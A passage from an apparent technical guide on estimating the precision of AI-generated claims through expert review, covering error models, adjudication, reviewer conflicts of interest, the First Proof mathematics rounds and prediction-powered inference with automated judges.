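θs<sub>1</sub>s<sub>2</sub>(1 − s<sub>3</sub>) + (1 − θ)α<sub>1</sub>α<sub>2</sub>(1 − α<sub>3</sub>).

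Three reviewers can produce eight such patterns of verdicts. The patterns' shares must add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: θ and two error rates for each reviewer. With two reviewers, there are only three independent shares for five unknowns.

A computer starts with a rough guess at whether each claim is correct, such as the majority verdict. It estimates the reviewers' error rates from that guess, uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is correct, and repeats these two steps until the numbers barely change. Suppose that precision is 85% and all three reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false acceptance rate of 0.3. A claim that all three accept then has a 99% chance of being correct, compared with 80% if one rejects it. The verdicts of a reviewer who accepts everything don't affect these probabilities, since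 acceptance by that reviewer is equally likely for correct and incorrect claims.

Multiplying the reviewers' error rates together, as the model does, is valid only if reviewers err independently once a claim's true status is fixed. They don't if they share a blind spot. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are incorrect. All three reviewers catch the 50 with obvious errors but accept the other 50 because they share a misconception. If they also accept every correct claim, their verdicts will never differ. The model will then estimate that the reviewers make no errors and that precision is 95%, when precision is really 90% and the reviewers miss half the incorrect claims. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same training won't reveal the problem.

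Reviewers will almost inevitably tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* addresses a similar problem in medicine, where some diseases lack a definitive test. For AI claims, a more reliable remedy is to include reviewers who use different methods. One might read a proof line by line while another looks for a counterexample. A random sample of the claims that every reviewer accepted should also get a deeper review.

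### Majority vote, adjudication and discussion

A team with several verdicts per claim also has to decide how to combine them. The table assumes independent reviewers who each accept 95% of correct claims and 30% of incorrect ones. The adjudicator, a more careful expert who decides only the claims on which two reviewers disagree, accepts 99% of correct claims and 5% of incorrect ones.

| Rule | Correct claims accepted | Incorrect claims accepted |
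|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 95% | 30% |
| Majority of three | 99% | 22% |
| All three must accept | 86% | 3% |
| Two reviewers, with an adjudicator for disagreements | 99.7% | 11% |

A majority vote does little to correct for lenient reviewers. If each reviewer accepts half of the incorrect claims, so does the majority. If each accepts 60%, the majority accepts 65%. Requiring unanimity rejects most incorrect claims but also one correct claim in seven. The Rogan-Gladen correction can account for the rejected correct claims when the goal is to estimate precision.

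Adjudication makes good use of a scarce specialist. If 85% of the claims are correct, the adjudicator has to read only 14% of all claims. But the first two reviewers will both accept 9% of the incorrect claims, or more if they share blind spots, and those claims never reach the adjudicator. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend also reviewing a random sample of the cases on which the first two verdicts agree.

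Discussion can correct mistakes that voting can't, because one expert may point out a step that the others overlooked. It can also lead the group to agree on a wrong answer, especially if a senior member speaks first. Experts should record their verdicts separately before they talk and keep those records. Verdicts given after the discussion are no longer independent, so they can't be used to fit a Dawid-Skene model.

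Some disagreements shouldn't be resolved. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish questions with a definite answer, such as whether a note includes an emergency instruction, from questions on which clinicians can reasonably differ, such as whether the note is complete enough. Adjudication suits the first kind. For the second, a single consensus label would hide the range of expert opinion, so it is better to report precision under each defensible standard.

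### The AI scribe study

The August 2026 study *One note in three* shows how hard it can be to interpret a small expert review, even a carefully designed one. It examined 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations. An AI model made twelve passes over every note, flagged 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue.

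Two AI models from different developers then read each of these candidates alongside the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if that was at all defensible. A third model decided the cases where they disagreed. Only 618 findings survived, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

To check the findings, a physician who was also an author of the study judged 21 findings drawn at random from the 618 and 9 candidates that the panel had rated highly important but refused. The 30 items were in random order, with nothing to show which group each came from, and each included the full note and transcript. The physician upheld 20 of the 21 findings (95.2%, Wilson interval 77.3% to 99.2%) and judged all 9 refused candidates to be genuine failures.

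An independent clinician then reviewed 16 new items in 44 minutes and judged all of them genuine, including 4 that the panel had refused. Together, the two reviewers accepted 45 of 46 items. They saw different items, so their agreement can't be calculated. Even if they had seen the same items, kappa would have been almost useless because nearly all the verdicts were positive.

One explanation for the endorsed refusals is that the panel was stricter than the clinicians, and there is some evidence for this. The more lenient of the two panel models reexamined 40 refused candidates that alleged an omission from a note and found only one factually baseless, though it was partly checking its own verdicts. The panel had refused most of the others because the missing fact was unimportant, not required or stated elsewhere in the note. If this explanation is right, the 618 findings are mostly real,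 and many more real failures are among the refusals. The panel refused 1,697 candidates that it had rated highly important, nearly three times the number of findings it published.

The study also measured the effect of strictness directly by having the harsher of the two models review 1,295 of the candidates again, with a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of candidates that the model verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A Rogan-Gladen correction can't reconcile these figures, because the two instructions set different standards for what counts as an error.

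The other explanation is that clinicians tend to accept whatever a checker flags. *One note in three* acknowledges that neither sitting can distinguish this from nearly all the flags being real. In a different sitting, the same physician reviewed ten refused omissions, abstained on two and called none wrongly refused. This shows the physician could say no, but the items were different, and most came with only part of the note. The study also cites an experiment in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine and agreed only weakly (AC1 of 0.24).

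The panel's refusal of a candidate didn't mean the candidate was false, so the sittings contained no claims known to be incorrect and can't be used to estimate α. If the physician accepted every real failure and half of all false flags, the 95.2% would correspond to a precision of 90%, and the interval of 77% to 99% would become 55% to 98%.

The review session would have been better if it had included flags known to be false, such as a flag for a missing allergy when the note clearly lists it. The corrected precision would still be about 95% if the physician had rejected 18 of 20 such flags, but it would be 88% if they had rejected only 8. Reviewing those 20 extra items would have taken less than an hour at the independent clinician's pace.

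## Independence and conflicts of interest among reviewers

Reviewers' error rates can depend on who chose them, who pays them and what they saw before they read a claim. A developer can make its batch look good without bribing anyone, by choosing its best claims for review, hiring experts with generous standards, or publishing only the favorable reviews. People use "independent review" to mean protection against any one of these, so it helps to ask about each separately.

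### Six questions about a review

| Question | What it can bias | How the bias arises |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the claims? | Selection | The developer sends the claims it trusts most |
| Who selects and pays the reviewers? | False acceptance rate | Reviewers who hope for more work give doubtful claims the benefit of the doubt |
| Who sets the standard? | False acceptance rate, measured against the standard readers assume | The rule allows repairs or omissions that readers would count as errors |
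| Who sees the results first? | Reporting | The developer withdraws bad claims or redefines the batch before publication |
| Who may publish a negative finding? | Reporting | A contract keeps an unfavorable review private |
| Do reviewers judge separately? | False acceptance rate of the combined verdict | One reviewer's mistake spreads to the others |

The size of these biases depends on the batch's precision. If pressure from a client raises the false acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, the acceptance rate rises by 4 points in a batch with 80% precision but only 1 point in a batch with 95% precision. Selective reporting can cause just as large a bias, even when every reviewer is honest. Suppose a developer commissions five separate reviews of a large batch with 85% precision, each covering 100 random claims, and publishes only the highest estimate. The published figure will average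 about 89%.

Conflicts of interest can also make reviewers too harsh. A competitor's employee has a reason to reject claims, and so does an expert who feels threatened by AI. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, the mathematician Anna Gilbert describes a lot of "us vs them" feeling among colleagues who wrote problems for a test of AI systems, and a reluctance to give the companies any glory. Reviewers who felt this way would accept fewer correct claims, and this lower sensitivity would make precision look too low.

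### Financial and statistical independence

Reviewers are financially independent if they have no financial stake in their verdicts. Statistical independence, which the Dawid-Skene model assumes, means only that their mistakes are unrelated. Neither kind implies the other. Two consultants paid by a developer may make unrelated mistakes, while two unpaid professors who trained in the same department may miss the same faulty definition.

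Financial pressure mostly shifts the average error rate, and adding reviewers under the same pressure doesn't help. Additional reviewers are also less useful than they appear when their judgments aren't statistically independent. Suppose two reviewers each accept 30% of incorrect claims. If they err independently, both accept 9% of them. If the second reviewer copies the first on half the claims, both accept 19.5%. Their agreement on incorrect claims also rises from 58% to 79%, so the review looks more reliable although it catches fewer errors.

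Habits that differ between firms also add uncertainty. Suppose six firms each judge 1,000 claims, and the correlation between verdicts from the same firm is only 0.005. The design effect is then 1 + 999 × 0.005, or about 6, so the 6,000 verdicts estimate precision about as well as 1,000 independent ones.

### OpenAI's assessment of its own proofs

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. The project's first two rounds, in February and June 2026, show how much a review can change when someone other than the developer runs it.

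*First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, set ten problems and warned that they shouldn't be considered a benchmark yet, partly because only a human expert could assess the answers. The organizers let anyone take part. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, they had no funding or formal grading and found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet.

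OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on February 14. Howlett's *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company believed six had a high chance of being correct, and that mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of those six. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the count to "at least five". The company now thought its proof of problem 2 was wrong, based on the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Several other attempts were still under review.

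OpenAI controlled most of this review. It chose the experts who gave feedback, decided what counted as a high chance of being correct, and saw the feedback first. For some problems, people at the company picked the best of a few attempts. They also asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after expert feedback, so the experts had helped shape some of the claims that the company then assessed. OpenAI acknowledged that the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. But it published all ten attempts, including the ones it doubted, which allowed outsiders to find the mistake.

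The revision is weak evidence of bias. If each of the six proofs had an 85% chance of being correct, there was a 62% chance that at least one was wrong. One failure in six is compatible with an error rate anywhere from 0.4% to 64%. The final count was also never official, because the organizers didn't formally verify either company's results. Howlett reported in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026) that by mid-March five of OpenAI's proofs appeared correct, and experts disagreed about one of six apparent solutions from Google's Aletheia system.

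### The second round

For the second round, the organizers took over nearly every decision that OpenAI had made for itself in February. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they ran four AI systems on ten new problems, with one attempt per problem and no human help. The teams had to agree in advance that the organizers could publish all the output, logs and code.

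The authors of the problems suggested referees, and the organizers recruited 30, three for each problem. The organizers gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that only the editors knew which system had written which. Each solution went to two or three referees, who met at Harvard for two days. They could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification but had instructions to make their own judgments. The editors then combined the reports into one of four grades:

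- Essentially flawless, with only stylistic disagreements.
- Minor revisions, for a few errors that someone could readily correct.
- Major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to fix.
- Reject, for a strategy that isn't clearly salvageable.

The top two grades counted as a pass. When referees weren't sure whether a gap was minor, the organizers asked them whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without further review. If so, the gap was minor. Referees could not grade a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

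The choice of pass mark had a large effect. The editors' decisions give these totals:

| Pass mark | Submissions that pass | Best system | Problems solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 of 39 (13%) | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Minor revisions or better | 17 of 39 (44%) | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Major revisions or better | 20 of 39 (51%) | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The organizers fixed their rule without knowing which systems it would favor. A developer that had seen the grades before choosing a rule could have picked the one that most favored its own system.

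Several solutions were hard to grade. ProofCouncil, a system from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, cited a "fact" in its solution to problem 8 that doesn't appear in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. One referee placed a solution to problem 10 by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro between the same two grades. Both solutions failed, as they would have under either grade. The referees agreed that one solution to problem 7 was too poorly written to publish, but it passed because the mathematics was correct.

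Problem 3 is a harder case. The task was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil settled some values, including every p = 1/k for a whole number k, but not all. All three referees recommended minor revisions. Requiring a complete answer would have lowered ProofCouncil's score from six to five, although the human solution was also incomplete.

*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives ProofCouncil a score of six out of ten, while *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives "six or seven" and attributes the uncertainty to answers near the pass mark. The official decisions suggest that the uncertainty instead comes from problem 6. ProofCouncil returned nothing for that problem because of repeated errors in OpenAI's service, as its developers also report in *ProofCouncil* (2026).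 Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that the system would otherwise have earned the top grade on the problem, since it had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all the others. Referees therefore passed six proofs, and a score of seven includes one that ProofCouncil never returned.

We can't tell from the two rounds how much independent grading changes a score, because the problems, models and standards all differed. OpenAI's internal model got at least five problems right by the company's own count in February, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got five right according to the referees in June. These similar scores don't show whether OpenAI graded leniently. To test that, outside referees would have to grade the February proofs under the same rule.

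The second round also had conflicts of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the project unrestricted donations, which helped provide modest research funding for each referee, but not for the editors or directors. OpenAI's model was among those tested. The problem writers had promised not to work or consult for AI companies during the project, but they suggested the referees and may have wanted their problems to look hard. One referee on problem 2 complained that a solution failed to cite the referee's own paper, whose arguments it had closely followed. The solution still passed, because the rule kept citations separate from correctness.

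For the third round, in October 2026, the organizers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.5 and a zero for declining to answer. Anthropic's Siege declined five problems and passed three of the five it answered, so its precision was 60% and its success rate 30%. ProofCouncil passed nine. *From Solvers to Research* cautions against pooling the second and third rounds because the problems and the scoring had changed.

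### What medicine has measured

Gilbert compares AI companies' support for such tests to drug companies' sponsorship of clinical trials. Researchers have studied that sponsorship for decades. The standard summary of their work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues that combined 75 papers comparing studies with and without industry sponsors.

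Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of unsponsored studies reach favorable conclusions, the second ratio implies that about two-thirds of sponsored ones do. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their own results.

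Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of trial quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they did better on blinding. Much of the difference may therefore come from decisions these checks don't cover, such as which treatment to compare a drug with and which results to publish. Some of it could also be legitimate if companies are good at choosing drugs that work.

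These ratios can't be used to correct acceptance rates for AI claims, because the review measured how often whole studies came out in a sponsor's favor, not how many individual claims were correct. Dividing a 94% acceptance rate by 1.27, for example, gives 74%, a number there is no reason to believe. The warning that a sponsor can influence the outcome without influencing any reviewer still applies, so for AI claims, control over selection and publication is at least as important as who pays the fee.

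Studies of blinding provide evidence about individual verdicts. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) examined 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which two groups of assessors judged the same outcome, one knowing which treatment each patient had received and the other not. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio for the treatment was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%. The two groups agreed about most patients, and a small number of misjudged patients produced the bias.

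The later MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard et al., 2020), found a different result. It analyzed 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. For subjective outcomes reported by an observer, the ratio comparing trials without blinded assessors to trials with them was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), or practically no average difference.

MetaBLIND had much more data, but it compared different trials, and trials that skip blinding may differ from the others in ways that hide a bias. The 2012 study compared verdicts on the same patients, which isolates the effect of blinding better. However, it had few trials, their ratios ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and researchers may have added a second assessor mainly where they expected trouble. The two intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so a modest average exaggeration fits both studies. I expect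 the effect to be small in most reviews and large in a few, with no reliable way to tell in advance which it will be in a given review.

Neither result applies directly to AI claims, because trials compare two groups of patients and a precision estimate has no comparison group. As a rough illustration, suppose that knowing the source multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1/0.64. An acceptance rate of 90% would rise to 93%, and one of 50% to 61%. If the effect were as small as MetaBLIND's average, neither rate would change noticeably.

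A team can measure the effect of knowing a claim's source directly by giving the same claims to reviewers who know the source and reviewers who don't. Suppose that, of 200 claims, 14 are accepted only by reviewers who know the source and 4 only by reviewers who don't. The difference in acceptance is 5 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so the approximate interval runs from 1 to 9 points. This requires 200 extra reviews, but it gives the team an estimate for its own reviewers to use in place of an analogy from medicine.

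### Anchoring on the AI's answer

The AI system itself can also reduce reviewers' independence through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who starts with the AI's argument, its confidence or an earlier verdict may accept more correct claims, but will probably accept more incorrect ones too.

The AI's explanation can have this effect even if it contains no useful information. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates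 became more accurate.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors to two groups and gave both a language model's advice on written cases. One group's advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was 73%, compared with 85% for the other, although all the doctors had trained in using AI and were free to ignore the advice. The experiment measured diagnosis rather than review, but reviewers face the same temptation to defer to AI when a wrong claim comes with a plausible explanation.

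When people see an AI's advice also affects their judgment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024), participants judged defendants in fictional criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterward.

Reviewers have to see the AI's argument when the argument is itself the claim, as with a proof. The referees in First Proof's second round found that AI solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest one, sometimes citing a paper that didn't contain the result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 4 quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such statement. Reviewers can guard against this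 by deciding which step should be difficult before they read the proof, then checking that step first.

For other kinds of claim, reviewers can form their judgments more independently of the model's output. A security expert can run the test input and see whether the program crashes before reading the model's account of why it matters. Someone checking a fact extracted from a document can find the answer in the document first and then compare it with the claim. Confidence scores and earlier verdicts can always stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded a first judgment.

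### Safeguards and their costs

Random assignment of claims to reviewers prevents a developer from sending its doubtful claims to its most lenient expert. It also makes lenient reviewers easier to identify. If two reviewers each judge 100 randomly assigned claims and accept 95% and 85%, the 10-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. However, some claims will go to reviewers who know less about them, so in specialized fields claims have to be randomly assigned among the few who are qualified.

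Blinding reviewers to the source requires little more than some administration. In *RMA* (2026), which presents a system for research mathematics, the researchers recruited the mathematicians who graded their own system, but they removed the systems' names, shuffled the solutions and had at least three experts judge each problem separately. For the February problems, they counted a solution as correct only if every expert accepted it. Hiding the names makes comparisons between systems fairer, but reviewers who know that every solution comes from an AI system may still be too harsh or too lenient toward all of them. Mixing in proofs written by people would help, though an expert may recognize the style.

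Collecting separate first verdicts means that each manuscript needs more than one review. In the second round of First Proof, 30 referees spent two days grading 39 solutions, or about 1.5 expert-days per solution. At that rate, reviewing all 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release would take about 1,100 expert-days, and reviewing a random sample of 59 would take about 90. These figures are probably low, because the second-round solutions were at most 12 pages long.

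Fees shouldn't depend on the verdict, but a flat fee per claim still rewards speed, and accepting a claim after a quick read is usually faster than finding the flaw in it. Paying by the hour removes that incentive but makes the budget harder to predict. Under either arrangement, reviewers may still favor the developer in the hope of future contracts. A developer can reduce that problem by giving the money to an outside body that chooses the reviewers, as First Proof does, or by committing to a fixed term that it can't cut short because of the results.

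The right to publish has to be in the contract before the review starts. By entering First Proof, teams gave up the chance to suppress a bad result. Reviewers of software flaws can immediately publish how many claims they accepted and rejected, then publish the details after the flaws are fixed. However, some developers will decline to take part if everything will be published, and those who agree may be the ones who expect to do well.

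The most direct test of a review body is to have a second body recheck its decisions. If the second body rechecks 40 randomly chosen claims that the first accepted and rejects 4, an estimated 10% of the accepted claims are bad, with an exact 95% interval from 3% to 24%. The second body should choose the 40 claims itself and shouldn't see the first body's reasons. It also needs a different client, or the two may share an incentive.

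### When only the developer's experts can do the work

Developers can reply that strict independence would often mean no review at all. They can't show an unpatched vulnerability to just anyone, and the security firms that Anthropic engaged have access and skill that most outsiders lack. In some branches of mathematics, only a handful of people can judge a proof. First Proof's organizers needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem, and one referee wrote that only a limited number of experts could understand a solution to problem 10. Someone also has to pay for the reviewing, which one organizer, Lauren Williams, called "kind of a painful, thankless task".

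This is a good argument for letting developers pay, but a weaker one for letting them make every other decision. A company can fund the experts and still let someone else draw the sample, set the standard and publish the totals. None of those tasks requires seeing a vulnerability or understanding a proof in detail. When an expert has a personal conflict, it is often enough for that expert to step aside. One of the problems that ProofCouncil's developers tried outside the competition came from a member of their own team, so they sent the solution to three outside specialists, who judged the argument likely correct. The specialists later helped that team member verify the proof for a follow-up publication, so their first verdict is a better example of independent review than the later, more thorough check.

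A developer that can't give up control of the review can at least disclose what it controlled. Readers who know that the developer picked the claims can rely on the identification bounds. If they know that it picked the reviewers, they can recalculate precision with a higher false acceptance rate. But they still won't know which rate is right, and disclosure can't recover the verdicts of an unpublished review.

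Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose that incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Expert reviewers have reputations to protect and may behave better than paid advisers in a laboratory, but a reader who sees "the developer funded this review" still can't tell how many points to subtract from the estimated precision.

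## Using automated judges to extend expert labels

An AI model used as an automated judge can usually label all 10,000 claims in a batch for far less than experts would charge to check 300 of them. But if the judge is too lenient, its acceptance rate will overstate the batch's precision, however many claims it labels. Having experts label a random sample of the same claims makes it possible to estimate how far off the judge's acceptance rate is.

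### Correcting the judge's average

Let y be 1 if the experts find a claim correct and 0 if they don't, and let f be the judge's verdict on the same scale. Assume for now that the experts are always right. The precision of the batch is then

p = (average of f over the batch) + (average of y − f over the batch).

This is true by arithmetic, because the two averages of f cancel. The first average is known exactly, since the judge has labeled every claim. The second is the judge's average error with its sign reversed, and the experts can estimate it from n random claims:

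p̂ = (1/N) Σ<sub>batch</sub> f<sub>i</sub> + (1/n) Σ<sub>sample</sub> (y<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub>).

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and extended it to medians, regressions and other quantities. They note that for a simple average, it is the difference estimator survey statisticians already knew.

Only the second term depends on which claims the experts draw, so the variance is

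Var(p̂) = (1 − n/N) × σ<sub>d</sub>²/n,

where σ<sub>d</sub>² is the variance of y − f across the batch. The formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues give has an extra term, σ<sub>f</sub>²/N, because they treat the batch itself as a sample from a larger population. That term belongs in the calculation when the estimate is meant to cover the AI system's future claims too.

The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is very inaccurate, because the average difference between the judge's and experts' labels in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average difference across all claims. If the judge accepts every claim, its average is 100%, and the correction subtracts the share that the experts rejected, which leaves the experts' own acceptance rate. A judge that labels claims at random also gives an unbiased estimate, but a much noisier one than the experts' labels alone would give.

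An automated judge reduces the number of expert labels needed when the difference between the expert's verdict y and the judge's verdict f varies less than y does. This happens when ρ > σ<sub>f</sub>/(2σ<sub>y</sub>), where ρ is the correlation between y and f, and σ<sub>y</sub> and σ<sub>f</sub> are their standard deviations.

### 10,000 claims and 300 expert labels

Suppose the judge accepts 9,200 of 10,000 claims, or 92%. Experts then label 300 random claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, with these results:

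| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 255 | 21 | 276 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Total | 261 | 39 | 300 |

The judge wrongly accepted 21 claims and wrongly rejected 6, so its acceptance rate in the sample was too high by 15/300, or 5 percentage points. The estimated precision is 92% − 5%, or 87%.

The difference y − f is −1 for 21 claims, 1 for 6 claims and 0 for the other 273. Its variance is 27/300 − 0.05², or 0.0875, and the standard error is

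√(0.97 × 0.0875/300) ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

The approximate 95% interval runs from 84% to 90%. The 300 expert labels alone also give an estimate of 87%. Their variance is 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.1131, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points and an interval from 83% to 91%. Reducing the standard error to 1.7 points without the judge would take about 380 expert labels, so the 10,000 automated verdicts improved precision as much as about 80 more expert labels would have.

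The two estimates agree because the judge happened to accept the same share of claims in the sample as in the batch. If the sample had contained too high a share of claims that the judge accepts, the experts' acceptance rate would probably have been too high, and adjusting for the judge's verdicts would have lowered the estimate.

The gain depends on the pattern of errors as well as their average. A judge could be too generous by 5 points in many ways:

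| Wrongly accepted by the judge | Wrongly rejected by the judge | Standard error (points) | Labels needed without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 1.2 | about 690 |
| 21 | 6 | 1.7 | about 380 |
| 30 | 15 | 2.2 | about 230 |

Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, but each one adds to the variance. Although the judge in the last row agrees with the experts on 85% of claims, the team would have gotten a better estimate without it.

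The formula also fails when the judge and the experts never disagree. The standard error is then zero, as it is for a textbook interval when every reviewed claim is correct. By the rule of three, if they agree on all 300 claims in a sample, they could still disagree on up to about 1% of the batch.

### Tuned weights and small label budgets

*PPI++* (2023) reduces the harm from a poor judge by adding a weight, λ:

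p̂<sub>λ</sub> = (experts' average in the sample) + λ × (judge's average in the batch − judge's average in the sample).

With λ = 1 this is the original estimate, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased judge. The λ that minimizes the variance is the covariance of the expert and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge verdicts. In the main example this is 0.0496/0.0736, or 0.67, which lowers the standard error from 1.7 to 1.6 points. For the judge with 45 errors it is 0.27, which lowers the standard error from 2.2 to 1.9 points, about the same as without a judge.

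When the judge only answers yes or no, a simpler calculation gives the same estimate. The experts accepted 255 of the 276 claims that the judge had accepted (92.4%) and 6 of the 24 that it had rejected (25%). Weighting these rates by the shares of the whole batch that the judge accepted and rejected gives 0.92 × 92.4% + 0.08 × 25%, or 87%. The tuned weight of 0.67 is the difference between the two rates. Tuning is therefore closely related to stratified sampling, with the judge's verdict defining the strata.

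*PPI++* describes the tuned estimate as never worse than using the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this holds only when there are many labels. The experts' labels are used to estimate both the precision and λ, and an error in λ adds noise. If the verdicts followed a bell curve, tuning would help only if the correlation exceeded 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels, 0.10 for 100 and 0.06 for 300. Correct-or-incorrect labels don't follow a bell curve, but Mani and colleagues suggest this kind of threshold as a rule of thumb.

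Under the same assumption, including a useless judge raises the variance by only about 5% with 20 labels and 0.3% with 300. Misleading intervals are a bigger danger. The usual calculation treats λ as known in advance, so the reported variance can't exceed the variance from the labels alone, even when the true variance does. In a test on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the tuned intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than ordinary intervals did.

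One remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the labels in half, calculates λ from each half, applies it to the other half and averages the results. This removes the bias and gave better coverage in the same test. But each λ comes from half as many labels, so the required correlation rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels. A team with only 20 or 30 labels should probably leave the judge out unless earlier batches show it is good.

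### Strata, smoothing and active selection

A judge may be reliable on some kinds of claims and poor on others. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge that can easily confirm a correct answer found in Wikipedia but has difficulty refuting a wrong one when a search returns nothing relevant. The paper's method calculates a corrected estimate for each stratum, using a separate λ for each, then averages the estimates weighted by stratum size. When estimating an average from large samples, this method has a variance no higher than the unstratified version's.

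However, the gains from stratifying and correcting overlap, so a correction adds little once the judge's score has been used to set the strata. Liu and colleagues tested corrections on human preferences between chatbot responses, using a quarter of the labels. Without score strata, the corrections reduced the squared error by roughly 4% to 38%. After the researchers sorted the responses into ten strata by the judge's score, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the labels, would have reduced the error by only another 1% to 3.5%. For the question-answering systems from their earlier comparison, the reduction would have been 1.5% to 5.3%. In one test, fitting a separate λ in each of the ten strata increased the error by 3% to 9%.

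A batch may also have many groups with only a few labels each, such as one group per software project. Kawano and colleagues calculate a judge-assisted estimate for each group, then pull it toward the value predicted by a regression across all the groups. The weight on the group's own estimate is σ²/(σ² + d), where d is that estimate's variance and σ² is the variance of the groups' true values around the regression. If both standard deviations are 5 points, the result is halfway between the group's own estimate and the regression's prediction. This can bias the estimate for an unusual group, but on two datasets with known outcomes it improved accuracy overall and kept coverage close to 95%.

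The judge can also decide which claims the experts read. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each claim an inclusion probability π in proportion to the judge's uncertainty, and estimate the average as

p̂ = (1/N) Σ [ f<sub>i</sub> + (y<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub>) ξ<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>i</sub> ],

where ξ is 1 for claims that the experts label and 0 for the rest. If every claim has the same π, this is the original prediction-powered estimate. One measure of uncertainty is twice the smaller of the judge's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect". A claim that the judge considers 60% likely to be correct then scores 0.8, and one at 99% scores 0.02, so the experts are 40 times as likely to read the first. In some of Zrnic and Candès's experiments, active selection saved more than 80% of the labels that a classical estimate would have needed.

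The method works badly when a judge is confident and wrong, because the judge's errors then fall on claims with small inclusion probabilities and large weights. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates overly noisy. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) also describes the original framework as brittle and replaces the fixed rule with a smooth selection policy learned from data.

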